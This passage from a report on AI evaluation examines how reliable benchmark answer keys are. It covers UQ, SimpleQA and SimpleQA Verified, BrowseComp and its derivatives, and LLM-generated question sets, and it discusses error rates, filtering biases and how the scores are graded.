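Reviewers were more forgiving of other answers. o4-mini explained how to estimate the temperature of a planet orbiting close to a black hole but left the final calculation to the reader. The asker would have accepted this answer because it had enough detail to finish the calculation, but said an ideal answer would have worked out one of the factors.

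A yes-or-no verdict doesn't suit answers like these. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a later benchmark of open problems in the theoretical sciences, uses four grades: solved, breakthrough partial, nontrivial partial and trivial partial. On one physics problem, a single reviewer, the language model Qwen, used all four grades across different models' solutions. On another, it graded every solution as solved. The extra grades record partial progress, but a reader still has to trust the reviewer's judgment.

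### How far to trust the human counts

People checked only 55% of the accepted answers. Nie and colleagues point out that this sample is biased toward wrong answers, because answers are easier to refute than to confirm. A reviewer can refute an answer in minutes by finding that a cited paper does not exist, while confirming a new proof may take a specialist days. The share of correct answers among the 87 unchecked ones is therefore probably higher than the 10% among those checked, though it is unknown by how much.

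The checks also varied in depth. The asker of a question about random matrices approved DeepSeek-R1's answer on first reading but planned to go through the details later. A mathematics doctoral student who co-authored the paper also judged the answer sound, but acknowledged that some steps might contain minor errors.

These counts are also not much use for judging the answers that the validator rejected. The only systematic evidence on those is a small study in which people and the validator judged the same answers to 25 UQ questions, 20 of them mathematical. o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o each answered all 25. People agreed with the validator on 92% of Gemini's answers and on all of the other models' answers. Nie and colleagues present this as evidence that the validator is useful to human reviewers.

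That agreement is weaker evidence of the validator's accuracy than it seems, because nearly all the answers were wrong. The validator accepted three of the 100 answers, all from Gemini. People accepted one of those three and, like the validator, rejected the other 97. A validator that rejected everything would have agreed with people on 99 answers, compared with 98 for the real one.

Agreement is more modest by Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. If people had accepted one of Gemini's 25 answers at random and the validator three, they would have agreed about 85% of the time. They actually agreed 92% of the time, a little less than half of the way from 85% to 100%. This gives a kappa of 0.47, which Nie and colleagues call "moderate". Kappa is undefined for the other three models because people and the validator rejected all of their answers.

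It is mildly reassuring that human reviewers found no correct answer among the 97 rejected ones, but the whole study had only one correct answer, which is too few for a useful estimate of recall. The reviewers also judged the validator's reasoning sound for at least 96% of the answers from o3, Claude and GPT-4o, but for only 76% of Gemini's.

### The leaderboard and GPT-5's missing confirmations

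Nie and colleagues intended human verification to continue on UQ's site, where anyone can review an answer and rate its correctness and their own confidence. They hoped public credit and the educational value of finding mistakes would attract reviewers, though they expected more AI enthusiasts than subject experts at first.

In June 2026, each model from the original study that appeared on UQ's leaderboard had the same number of confirmed answers as in Nie and colleagues' August 2025 paper. Many accepted answers were still waiting for a reviewer, including at least ten of the 25 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and at least two from DeepSeek-R1, according to UQ's lists of those models' answers.

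GPT-5, which was not in the original study, had the highest pass rate on the leaderboard. The validator accepted 88 of its 500 answers, or 17.6%, but reviewers had confirmed none of them. According to UQ's page for the model, it "has not solved any questions in all categories yet". That could mean that reviewers had rejected all 88 answers, checked only some, or checked none.

It seems unlikely that people checked all 88 of GPT-5's answers. At the rate they had confirmed other models' answers, they would have confirmed about nine. No other model had new confirmations either, which suggests that reviewing had largely stopped. But the leaderboard shows GPT-5's result as 0 out of 500, with an asterisk, and ranks it sixth, one place below DeepSeek-R1, which had 11 accepted answers and one confirmed.

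## SimpleQA and its cleaned version: obscure facts with conflicting sources

Most answers in SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, are names, dates or numbers, unlike the proofs and half-remembered plots that UQ's reviewers had to judge. Two people had to give the same answer before a question entered the set. The questions are obscure, but each answer has already been published, usually on Wikipedia. Published answers can still be wrong, and websites can give conflicting answers.

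### How OpenAI collected the questions

According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), the company hired people it calls AI trainers to browse the web and write questions. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time. A trainer could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, for example, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. The question had to ask for either the city or the company. The trainer also supplied the answer and a link to a page that supported it.

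The writer also saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one of them was wrong. This mild filter partly explains why early scores were low. The best of the eight models Wei and colleagues tested, o1-preview, answered 42.7% of the questions correctly. The Decoder (2024), a technology news site, misread the early scores, then published a correction explaining that they didn't reflect the models' overall abilities.

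The second annotator answered each question without seeing the first annotator's answer. Wei and colleagues dropped questions on which the two disagreed, as well as any whose answer the second annotator thought was disputable or might change. They also required the two annotators' links, two to four per question, to come from at least two website domains.

### An estimated error rate of 3%

In the quality check on 1,000 randomly chosen questions, 41 of the third trainer's answers really differed from the key. Seven were incomplete, such as giving only a year when the question asked for a month and year, and six contradicted the page the trainer cited. The other 28 revealed faults in the benchmark, so Wei and colleagues put its error rate at about 3%.

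Some of the faulty questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Others had more than one right answer. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for instance, was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. Sometimes reputable sources disagreed, as History.com and Wikipedia do about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve.

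With a sample of 1,000, chance alone makes this estimate uncertain by about one percentage point in either direction. More seriously, the estimate includes only faults that led the third trainer to a different answer. It treats the key as right whenever the third trainer agreed with it, even if all three trainers had read the same mistaken web page.

### Two people, one web page

Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, or 81%. The rule about two domains doesn't guarantee an independent source, because many other sites copy Wikipedia. One SimpleQA question asks for the date of the 1985 mayoral election in St. Louis. Its only two links lead to the Wikipedia article on the election and to the same article on WikiRoulette, a site that displays random Wikipedia pages. Another asks when the Canadian politician David Sweet was born. It has four links on three domains: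 two to his Wikipedia article, one to a copy of that article and one to DBpedia, a database that draws its facts from Wikipedia. Both dates may well be right, but the extra links don't help confirm them.

Sometimes the answer suggests that both trainers used the same source. One question asks for the GPS coordinates of Malawi, a country more than 800 km long. The reference answer is precise to a hundredth of a second of arc, or about 30 centimeters on the ground. Two people who each looked for the middle of the country would be unlikely to agree that closely, so if both trainers gave those coordinates, they almost certainly copied them from the same data.

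Suppose that web pages are wrong about 5% of obscure facts. If two annotators consult unrelated pages, both pages will be wrong for about 0.25% of questions (5% of 5%), and the annotators will give the same wrong answer even less often. In a set of 1,000 questions, they will agree on two or three wrong answers at most. If they consult the same page, or a copy of it, they will agree on 50 wrong answers, and a third person who finds that page will agree with them.

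Errors that the answer key takes from Wikipedia can also raise a model's score, because language models learn from Wikipedia too and may have memorized the same mistakes.

### From 4,326 questions to 1,855

In September 2025, a team at Google released a smaller, cleaned version of the benchmark. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reported how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored after each stage of the cleaning.

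They measured its performance by F1, which Wei and colleagues had also used. A grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares, the correct answers among all questions and the correct answers among attempted questions. If *c* is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and *t* is the share it attempts, the formula simplifies to

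F1 = 2*c* / (1 + *t*)

For a model that attempts every question, F1 equals accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the final questions, so its F1 scores are almost the same as its accuracy. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% and answered 19.2% of all questions correctly, which gave it an F1 of 28.3%.

| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
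| One question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Questions with similar meaning removed | 2,871 | 54.4% |
| Questions with similar wording removed | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Publishers' restrictions respected | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Topics and answer types balanced | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| Conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Ranges added for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
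| Easiest questions removed | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The first 1,662 questions were removed for repetition. SimpleQA contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and small clusters on Indian vehicle-registration codes and *South Park* episodes. Haas and colleagues blame the trainers' incentives. A trainer who finds a useful website can write many questions quickly by changing only the name of the town.

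A single mistake can also affect many questions in such a cluster. A town's founding date could mean the date of its first settlement or the date it legally became a municipality. If a website uses one meaning and the questions intend the other, dozens of reference answers could be wrong. The Colombian cluster alone has about as many questions as there would be wrong answers in the whole benchmark at the estimated 2.8% error rate.

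The next step removed 809 questions because they cited websites whose owners use technical controls offered by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic to manage how AI companies use their content. An obscure fact may appear on only a few sites, so a model whose developer respects those controls may never have been trained on the answer. Gemini's F1 rose by only 0.6 points after this step.

### Balancing the set and removing disputed questions

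The balancing stage cut another 637 questions, mainly to even out the types of answer. Dates made up 33% of the answers in SimpleQA and, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, make up 22% in the final version.

When Haas and colleagues chose which questions to keep from a cluster or an overrepresented category, they favored those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. Like any filter that favors questions models get wrong, this preference probably left more faults among the 1,218 remaining questions than random selection would have.

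Haas and colleagues then looked for conflicts between sources. They compared the pages linked in SimpleQA with the findings of several language models that could search the web. For non-numeric answers, they removed questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources supported different answers, and corrected the reference answer where they could. For numeric answers, they used a language model that could run code to check whether the sources' figures were within 5% of the reference answer, and removed the questions that failed. The two steps removed 145 of the 1,218 questions (12%), and Gemini's F1 rose from 54.0% to 56.5%.

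The rise doesn't show whether the score became more accurate, because removing a question can raise the score whether its answer key is right or wrong. If the key to a question like the one about Nixon's retirement has the wrong date, a model that gives the right date is marked wrong, and removing the question makes the score more accurate. But if the key is right and a search-equipped model found the wrong date on another site, removing the question hides a real mistake by any model that repeats that date.

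Gemini's F1 of 54.0% on the original 1,218 questions corresponds to roughly 658 answers that match the key, and its 56.5% on the 1,073 questions left after cleaning corresponds to roughly 606. Ignoring the answers that the team corrected, Gemini matched the key on only about 52 of the 145 removed questions. If Gemini's answers were right and the key was wrong on the other 93, its score on the original set should have been about 62%. If the key was right on all of them, 54% was accurate, and the score rose after cleaning only because the remaining questions were easier.

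Both things probably happened. Most of the increase came from the non-numeric questions. Haas and colleagues reviewed those conflicts themselves and removed questions they considered clearly ambiguous, so many of those removals were probably justified. The numeric step relied more on an automated rule, but it added only 0.4 points. To settle this, someone would have to find the true answer to each removed question.

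For the same reason, the 12% removal rate doesn't show that the original 3% estimate was four times too low. Wei and colleagues took a random sample and counted faults that led a third person to a different answer. Haas and colleagues counted conflicts between sources in a set they had already made harder, and a source can conflict with a correct answer key. Neither method can detect an error that every available source repeats. If five websites copy a wrong date from Wikipedia, a model with search finds five pages that agree, and the question passes.

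### How close a number has to be

The original grading instructions required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure. Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with a range written into each numeric reference answer. Of 201 numeric answers, they kept 89 exact because these were small counts or quantities that allow no approximation. They allowed a margin of about 1% for 84 medium-sized numbers and about 5% for 12 very large ones. The other 16 were identifiers, codes or other numbers that are not meaningful quantities.

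The questions stayed the same at this stage, but Gemini's F1 rose by 1.9 points to 58.4%, which corresponds to about 20 more correct answers. If the margins explain the whole increase, about one in five of the 96 questions that received one changed from wrong to right.

Some of these changes are easy to defend. One question asks how long P. N. Bhagwati served as Chief Justice of India. The reference answer is one year and 161 days, but a model answered one year and 162 days, which may only reflect a different way of counting the first or last day. Another question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, and a model's answer was 46 lower. The new range accepts any answer between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157, so "about 2.1 million" could get full credit even though the question asks for an exact number.

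A range can also hide a disagreement. SimpleQA's key gives the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour as 105 km. A model answered that the organizers had shortened the race to 103 km because of extreme heat. This answer was wrong under the old rule, but the new one accepts anything from 103 to 107 km, so the model gets the point even though nobody has established how long the race was.

### Making the test hard again

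Cleaning had made the benchmark easier. To leave developers room for improvement, Haas and colleagues removed 73 questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly. Judging by the change in F1, Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered about 71 of them correctly too. Its score fell to 55.6%, although neither the model nor the remaining reference answers had changed.

This is only half a point above its score on the original benchmark. F1 rose by 4.4 points while the team resolved conflicts and added ranges, then fell by 2.8 when it removed easy questions, so the half-point difference understates the effect of the errors in SimpleQA.

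Average F1 across the 13 models tested was 0.3 points lower on the new version, but some models' scores changed much more. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4, while o4-mini gained 2.9. GPT-4o had helped to select the questions, and the two Claude models are successors to another model that had, so these three may have been at a disadvantage.

### Scores since the release

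In the original comparison, where models had to answer from memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with an F1 of 55.6%, followed by GPT-5 with 52.3% and o3 with 51.9%. When Haas and colleagues allowed search and other tools, performance was nearly perfect, and they concluded that the benchmark is suitable only for testing memory. The near-perfect performance is weaker evidence that the answer key is correct, because they had already removed questions on which search-equipped models found conflicting answers.

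Scores for answering from memory rose quickly. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google has since released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the leading models of late 2026 probably score higher.

Comparisons also depend on how readily each model guesses. Under the formula, a guess raises F1, on average, if its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F1. A model with an F1 of 50% gains even from guesses with a 30% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that F1 can reward guessing and suggested subtracting points for wrong answers instead. With a penalty of nine points per wrong answer, a model must get more than 90% of its attempts right to score above zero, and none of the models they tested did.

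Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark independently, reports plain accuracy and now encourages every model to guess. Without this encouragement, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. In August 2026, after testing nine possible instructions on 12 models, Epoch AI began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for mistakes. The average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch AI retired its earlier scores.

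## Web-browsing questions written backwards from an obscure page

A SimpleQA question names the thing it asks about, so models with web search found nearly all the answers in the cleaned version. To test search itself, benchmark builders began writing questions backwards, picking a fact on a little-read page and then describing it through clues that don't name it. Most later benchmarks of this kind are modeled on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 such questions. According to *LakeQA* (2026), BrowseComp's writers began with a known fact and added conditions until that fact was the only answer. They checked that a handful of simple searches didn't reveal the answer and that leading models couldn't find it. If another person found it within ten minutes, they added more conditions.

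### Easy to confirm, hard to show that nothing else fits

*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the Chinese web. One question asks for a television drama whose second female lead entered show business in 1993, whose first female lead is married to a man from Huzhou, and whose male lead appeared on the Spring Festival Gala "six years later". Anyone who has the title can check these clues in a few minutes, but to show that no other drama fits, they would need the cast of every Chinese drama and the actors' biographies.

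Sometimes the possible answers form a short list. *Bathys*, a report on search models (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a film question whose clues point to Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine. Any two of them have made several films together, but only *The Dark Knight Rises* features all three. Readers can confirm this because cast lists are public. Most clues about obscure pages can't be checked against a list like this.

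Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, moved questions from several benchmarks onto a fixed collection of 553 million web documents. They concede that proving a question has no second answer would still mean checking every document, which is infeasible. Instead, they reject a question if any plausible rival answer remains unresolved, and they don't count a failure to find evidence about a rival as ruling it out.

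Zhou and colleagues measured how often a second valid answer turned up. They started with 404 questions, each designed to have one answer by writers with a master's degree or doctorate. Five AI systems tried each question, and people checked whether any of their answers differed from the reference answer but still met every condition. They found such answers for 115 questions (28%), which the team dropped. The check could find only alternatives that one of the systems proposed, and it probably missed some, since no system tested on the remaining 289 questions got more than 42.9% right. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a similar check.

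Trying to make questions harder makes the problem worse. Question writers can easily make a clue harder to search for by making it vaguer, such as by replacing an exact year with a decade or a named school with "a school", but more candidates then fit the clue.

### Evidence records and fingerprints

*HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) documents its questions more carefully than most benchmarks. Fluent speakers wrote the 423 questions, which are in 13 languages. With each question, the writer submitted the answer, acceptable variants, links, the dates of access and a short account of one path to the answer. The writer also recorded exactly where the evidence was, such as a page number, a moment in a video or a point on a map.

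A second annotator then checked that the question was clear, the evidence was accessible and the answer was correct and unique. A member of the core team checked it again. In SimpleQA, the second annotator had to find the answer from scratch, whereas here the check started from the question writer's answer and evidence. That is a good way to catch a misread page, but someone who already knows the intended answer is less likely to find a different one.

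When the clues were too loose, the second annotator asked for a "fingerprint", a detail that is useless for searching but identifies the intended answer. Aji and colleagues give the example of a book that contains exactly 13 illustrations of cats. Suppose ten other books fit the remaining clues, and one book in a thousand has exactly 13 cat illustrations. The chance that any of the ten also fits the fingerprint is about 1%. A fingerprint is therefore likely to rule out even candidates that nobody has thought of. But it also adds a source of error, because a solver who counts the cat on the cover may reject the right book.

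### Removing 77 questions that models answered from memory

The authors submitted 500 questions. To find those that didn't require a search, Aji and colleagues gave them to seven models without internet access.

| Models that answered correctly | Questions | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 379 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 67 | 23 |
| Two or more | 54 | 54 |
| Total | 500 | 77 |

When only one model answered a question correctly, the answer could be a lucky guess, for example the name of a well-known Indonesian city. The team therefore removed the question only if its answer was too specific to guess, such as a precise measurement. A language model first judged whether the answer could be guessed, and a person confirmed the judgment.

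Removing questions that models can answer from memory makes sense for a test of search. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, on 80 questions derived from BrowseComp, it answered 52.5% of them without searching. But this filter, like a failure screen, tends to raise the share of faulty questions, because models answering from memory rarely give the same wrong answer as the reference. If 25 of the 500 questions were faulty and the filter removed none of them, their share would rise from 5% to 5.9%.

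### The bank near the speed-limit sign

One of the German questions starts with a video about update 1.58 of the driving game ETS2, in which a YouTuber drives through a city to show its redesigned map. He remarks that the developers put a 30 speed-limit sign on the right pole but left out the sidewalk's cobblestones. On the actual street, a bank stands a short way behind that sign, to the left. The question asks which of the bank's continuing operations had the second-highest operating profit, according to its remuneration report for 2010. The reference answer is "Wealth Management & Swiss Bank".

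A solver has to find the video, the remark, the street, the bank, the report and the right figures, in that order. The second annotator can check each step by following the author's links, but almost any step could allow a second answer. Another YouTuber may have made a similar remark about another street. "Left" depends on which way the solver is facing, and there may be more than one bank nearby. Banks publish several measures of profit, which may rank their divisions differently. The question's wording reduces some of this ambiguity by specifying the report, the year and "continuing" operations.

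The last step also means a model could match the answer key without finding the right branch. A large bank has only a handful of divisions, so a model that found another branch of the same bank, or guessed, might still name the correct division.

### Eleven answers that differed from the key

Aji and colleagues had native speakers try 30 randomly chosen questions, ten each in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. The participants could search the web but not use AI assistants, and they could give up after an hour. The median attempt took 55 minutes.

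| Language | Matched the key | Differed | Gave up | Matched by Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Thai | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Vietnamese | 6 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| All | 15 | 11 | 4 | 13 |

Aji and colleagues report this as a human accuracy of 50%, which treats all 11 differing answers as mistakes, but some may be correct. The participant may have misread a clue, the author may have misread one when writing the question, or both answers may fit, which would make the question faulty. If all 11 answers fit, the participants would have been right on 26 of the 30 questions, or 87%. The true figure is probably much closer to 50%, because the questions are hard and the author had the evidence at hand. To settle it, someone would have to check both answers to each disputed question against every clue, preferably without knowing which was the reference answer.

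The matches are more informative. The participant and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the tested models, both matched the key on only eight questions, but at least one of them matched it on 20. On those 20, a solver without the author's notes reached the author's answer, which is good evidence that the answer fits the clues. The key's answers to the other ten lack that support. If the participant and Gemini had given the same answer to one of those ten, that would be a reason to suspect the key.

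### The 244 questions that no model solved

Aji and colleagues tested five models, each with its own company's search tool. Gemini 3.7 Flash matched the answer key on 134 of the 423 questions (31.7%). On 244 questions (58%), no model had a recorded correct answer, although two of these questions had at least one unresolved result. They treat these 244 questions as room for improvement, but the results alone don't distinguish a hard question from a faulty one.

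Many of the 244 unsolved questions are probably just hard. Models failed most often when the evidence was in an image or a graph, or when the question mentioned a particular page or magazine issue. The choice of search tool also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the five models, matched the answer key on 81 questions with OpenAI's search and on 113 with a different one. And 49 of the 179 solved questions were solved by only one model, so a sixth model would probably solve some of the 244. But evidence in images and old magazines is also harder for a second annotator to check, so faults may be more common among questions that depend on it.

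Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the supporting documents for 34 CMASS questions it had missed when it had to search for evidence. It then answered 32 correctly, and human verification confirmed that it was wrong on the other two. The evidence records in HyperBrowseComp would allow the same test on the 244 unsolved questions. If a model still missed the reference answer with the evidence, people would have a reason to recheck the question. Finding the reference answer would show that the evidence supports it, but not that it is the only correct answer, because the documents were chosen to lead to it.

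### Ten faulty questions in a sample of 200

Researchers have since audited parts of BrowseComp and a derivative, BrowseComp-Plus. The derivative uses 830 of the questions, according to the *BrowseComp-Plus* project page, and supplies a fixed collection of documents to search. Its builders found faulty questions while looking for supporting documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) describes one that asks for a book whose author later returned to acting, but the writer and the actor were two people with the same name. This mistake is easy to make when writing clues by following a name from one page to another.

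Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FINEVERIFY*, found the same kind of mistake in a more systematic audit. They built a validator that splits a question into its separate requirements, about 13 per question for BrowseComp-Plus. For each proposed answer, it searches the documents and marks every requirement as supported, not found or contradicted. They used it to flag suspect questions among 200 chosen at random, in two ways:

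- A model gave the reference answer, but the validator marked at least one requirement as not found or contradicted.
- A model gave several different answers over repeated attempts, and the validator found support for every requirement for more than one of them.

Two of the researchers then examined each flagged question independently, using web search if they wanted. They counted a question as faulty only if both agreed, and found ten faulty questions, or 5%.

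Four of the ten had false clues. One asked about an article on *The Little Mermaid* and said its author had won an architecture medal, which had actually gone to someone else with the same name. Another described a rapper's debut album as a mixtape. A third misstated how long a man attended school, and a fourth gave a mosque over 60% more floor area than Wikipedia lists and misdated a nearby hospital. The researchers kept the reference answers and corrected the clues. Such errors can still lower a model's score, because a model that checks every clue may find the right answer and reject it.

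The other six questions had more than one valid answer. In three of them, the answers were distinct. An esports player had belonged to several earlier teams, an author had written two books about opium, and two scientists had each written papers that fit the clues. In the other three, the answers were variants of one name, such as "Peaceful Valley" and "Peaceful Valley Gardens", which many graders would accept.

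The 5% is a minimum. The first method can't flag a question whose reference answer is so wrong that no model ever gives it. The second flags a question only if a model finds both answers and the validator finds support for both in a limited collection of documents, so it misses rival answers on pages outside that collection. The validator also makes mistakes. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 266 of its judgments and disagreed with ten, including five where it had marked an unsupported requirement as supported. They checked only flagged questions for faults, whereas the audit of a conversation benchmark described in *RealCompanion* (2026) also checked 119 unflagged items and found none faulty.

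Even so, most of the wrong answers on these benchmarks are probably due to model errors. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) examines 335 BrowseComp questions that a search system based on GPT-5 got wrong. In 195 of them, the system found the reference answer while searching but didn't choose it. *ArcticSwarm* attributes all 195 to the system's failure to verify its candidates. Some of the answers it chose may have fit the clues equally well, but if 5% of BrowseComp's questions were faulty, that would explain at most about 63 of the 335 wrong answers.

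### Misspelled names and a second actor

Chen and colleagues found eight problems in BrowseComp's answer key while grading their own models. Two were misspellings, "Arumah Oteh" for Arunma Oteh and "Masata Kato" for Masato Kato. Five others involved punctuation or fuller or alternative names.

The eighth question does have two answers. It asks for an actor born in the 1950s who had two children as of 2023, and gives ranges of years for his father's birth and marriage, his own marriage, and the founding of a school he attended. The reference answer is the Indian actor Rishi Kapoor. Chen and colleagues found that the American actor Matthew Modine also fits if the Stella Adler Studio of Acting, founded in 1949, counts as a school.

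A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose 2,000 actors born in the 1950s have well-documented lives, and the clues about father, school, marriage and children are four independent conditions, each true of one actor in five. About three actors would then meet all four (2,000 ÷ 5⁴ = 3.2). A question writer who started from Kapoor would have no reason to think of the other two.

### When each team repairs the key for itself

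Chen and colleagues counted all the alternatives as correct, including Modine. That seems fair to their models, but it makes their scores harder to compare with the competing scores, most of which they copied from other teams' reports. In those reports, a model that answered "Modine" may have been marked wrong.

Such repairs also tend to favor the team that makes them. A team that looks for errors while grading its own model will mostly find valid answers from that model. It also has to judge disputes in which it has an interest, such as whether an acting studio is a school. Other models may have given valid answers to other questions and received no credit.

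The effect on the score is small. Eight questions out of 1,266 account for at most 0.6 points, and the larger of the two Bathys models scored 80.5%. Most graders would accept several of the spelling variants anyway. But the leading models are so close that a few repaired questions could change their order. In the comparison that Chen and colleagues published, Claude Sonnet 5 has 84.7%, GPT-5.5 has 84.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 has 84.3%. Differences in search tools and retries could also change the order. The Bathys models, for example, could retry if they rated their own first attempt as unsound.

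Zhao and colleagues handled their corrections more carefully. They published all ten and used the corrected questions to compare several methods of choosing an answer. They then repeated the comparison on 150 other questions they had not corrected. With GPT-5-mini, their method scored 11.0 points higher than a single attempt on the corrected set and 10.7 points higher on the uncorrected one, so the corrections don't explain the gain. Scores from the two sets still aren't interchangeable with each other or with scores on all 830 questions.

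Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues changed much more. Their August 2026 release contained 57 BrowseComp-Plus questions with the original wording and answers. The October release has 80 questions, and they reworded, narrowed or otherwise altered 43 of them. They ask anyone reporting a score to name the version used.

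## Question sets generated and checked by language models

Each of HyperBrowseComp's questions began with a fluent speaker finding an obscure page and writing clues to it. Language models can write such questions much faster. They usually start from documents or from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a song and its writer. A multi-step question describes something through several of these links without naming it. Other models, or the same model with a different prompt, then check each question, and people review some or all of the questions that pass.

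### From Wikipedia links to a question

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese technology company Meituan, describe a full pipeline of this kind in *LoHoSearch*. They argue that human writers tend to choose subjects they know, which keeps questions too easy. Their knowledge graph has about 7.6 million entities, one for each page of the English Wikipedia, and 265 million relations, one for each hyperlink.

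To build a question, a program picks a page with few incoming links as the answer, then picks three pages that the answer links to. At least four pages of the same type, including the answer, must link to each of the three. Any two of these links must fit more than one page of that type, and all three together must fit only the answer. The program then describes each linked page through one or two of its own links instead of naming it. Nearly half of the questions use a denser network of ten pages instead.

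DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model, turns each link into a vague description and combines the descriptions into a question. The answer to one question is the album *The Best of No Angels*. According to the clues, this album includes singles from another album by a group formed on a reality television series, a track by a writer who shares a name with an award winner, and tracks by a producer who studied a discipline with three classic methods, apparently social work.

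The questions then go through several automated checks.

| Check | What the models test |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | Can a search engine or a model identify a hidden page from its description? |
| Coverage | Does the question contain every chosen link, with nothing added or distorted? |
| Support | Does the reference answer meet every condition? |
| Uniqueness | Do search systems of differing ability find another answer that fits? |
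| Difficulty | Does a search system built on DeepSeek-V3.2 repeatedly get the question right? |

The program can prove that an answer is unique in the graph, but not that it is the only correct answer. An album may include a track by a certain writer even if its Wikipedia page doesn't link to him. Many songwriters also share a name with somebody who has won an award. The uniqueness check should catch competing answers, but, as with BrowseComp-ZH, only if one of the systems proposes them.

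Professional annotators reviewed the questions that passed. They accepted 75.5% unchanged and 22.3% after minor rewording, and discarded 2.2%. These shares fit a pool of 556 questions, with 12 discarded and 544 kept. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues take the figures as a sign of high quality, but the annotators could confirm that the answer was unique for only 70.8% of the questions. For the rest, about 160, they looked for another valid answer, found none and kept the question.

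That was a reasonable decision, but it means the 2.2% includes only faults the annotators could see. If one in ten of those 160 questions had a second answer, the finished benchmark would contain more faulty questions than the review removed. The difficulty check kept questions that models failed, so it would have let through any faulty question that reached it. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 34.7%, and no other scored above 16%.

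### Computing the answer before writing the question

*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) includes a much more detailed human check. Its questions combine searching with calculation. For example, one might describe a mountain through clues and ask for the air pressure at its summit, so the solver has to identify the mountain, look up its height and apply a formula.

The pipeline first computes the reference answer by applying a formula to figures from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, or from specialist sources such as company filings with the US financial regulator. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then extracts clues from links up to two steps away. The pipeline automatically compares each clue with Wikipedia before the model writes the question. It then reruns the calculation, checks the text for the hidden name and discards questions that seem ambiguous.

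Finally, gpt-oss-120b attempts each question ten times from memory and ten times with web and programming tools. The pipeline keeps a question only if the model is right less than half the time in each setting, so this step is another filter that selects questions a model tends to get wrong.

Lee and colleagues stress that no reference answer comes from a language model. This rules out a model's arithmetic mistakes, but an answer may still be wrong because the figure used to calculate it is out of date or the clues describe something other than the intended subject.

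### Eighty-six faulty questions out of 354

Seven annotators, each with more than five years' experience in evaluating question-answering systems and annotating language data, checked the 354 questions that remained. Two annotators worked on each of the five subject areas. For each question, they saw the reference answer, the chain of facts, the code and the Wikipedia articles. They judged whether the clues identified the right thing and whether the question was clear and free of false descriptions. They had to explain every rejection. The paper's first author then reviewed all their verdicts against the original data and made the final decisions.

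| Subject | Questions | Faulty | Stale or wrong data | Invented relation | Flattened step | Ambiguous description | Wrong entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 104 | 35 (34%) | 22 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Biochemistry | 53 | 16 (30%) | 2 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Security | 48 | 13 (27%) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| History | 73 | 11 (15%) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Geophysics | 76 | 11 (14%) | 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
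| All | 354 | 86 (24%) | 30 | 19 | 4 | 24 | 9 |

Most of the stale data was in finance, where companies report new figures every quarter. Rerunning the calculation can't catch this, because the code uses the same stale figure and gets the same answer. Neither of the annotators' two criteria covered whether the figures were current, so the annotators may have missed some stale ones. More of the answers will go out of date as companies publish new accounts.

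An invented relation is a claim in the question that the data doesn't support. Wikidata records that certain compounds were found in certain organisms, but the model wrote that the organisms produced them. In another question, it described two unrelated capes as "twin headlands". The model added that phrase while writing the question, after the comparison with Wikipedia, and the later checks didn't compare the finished text with the facts. LoHoSearch's coverage check is designed to catch this kind of mistake.

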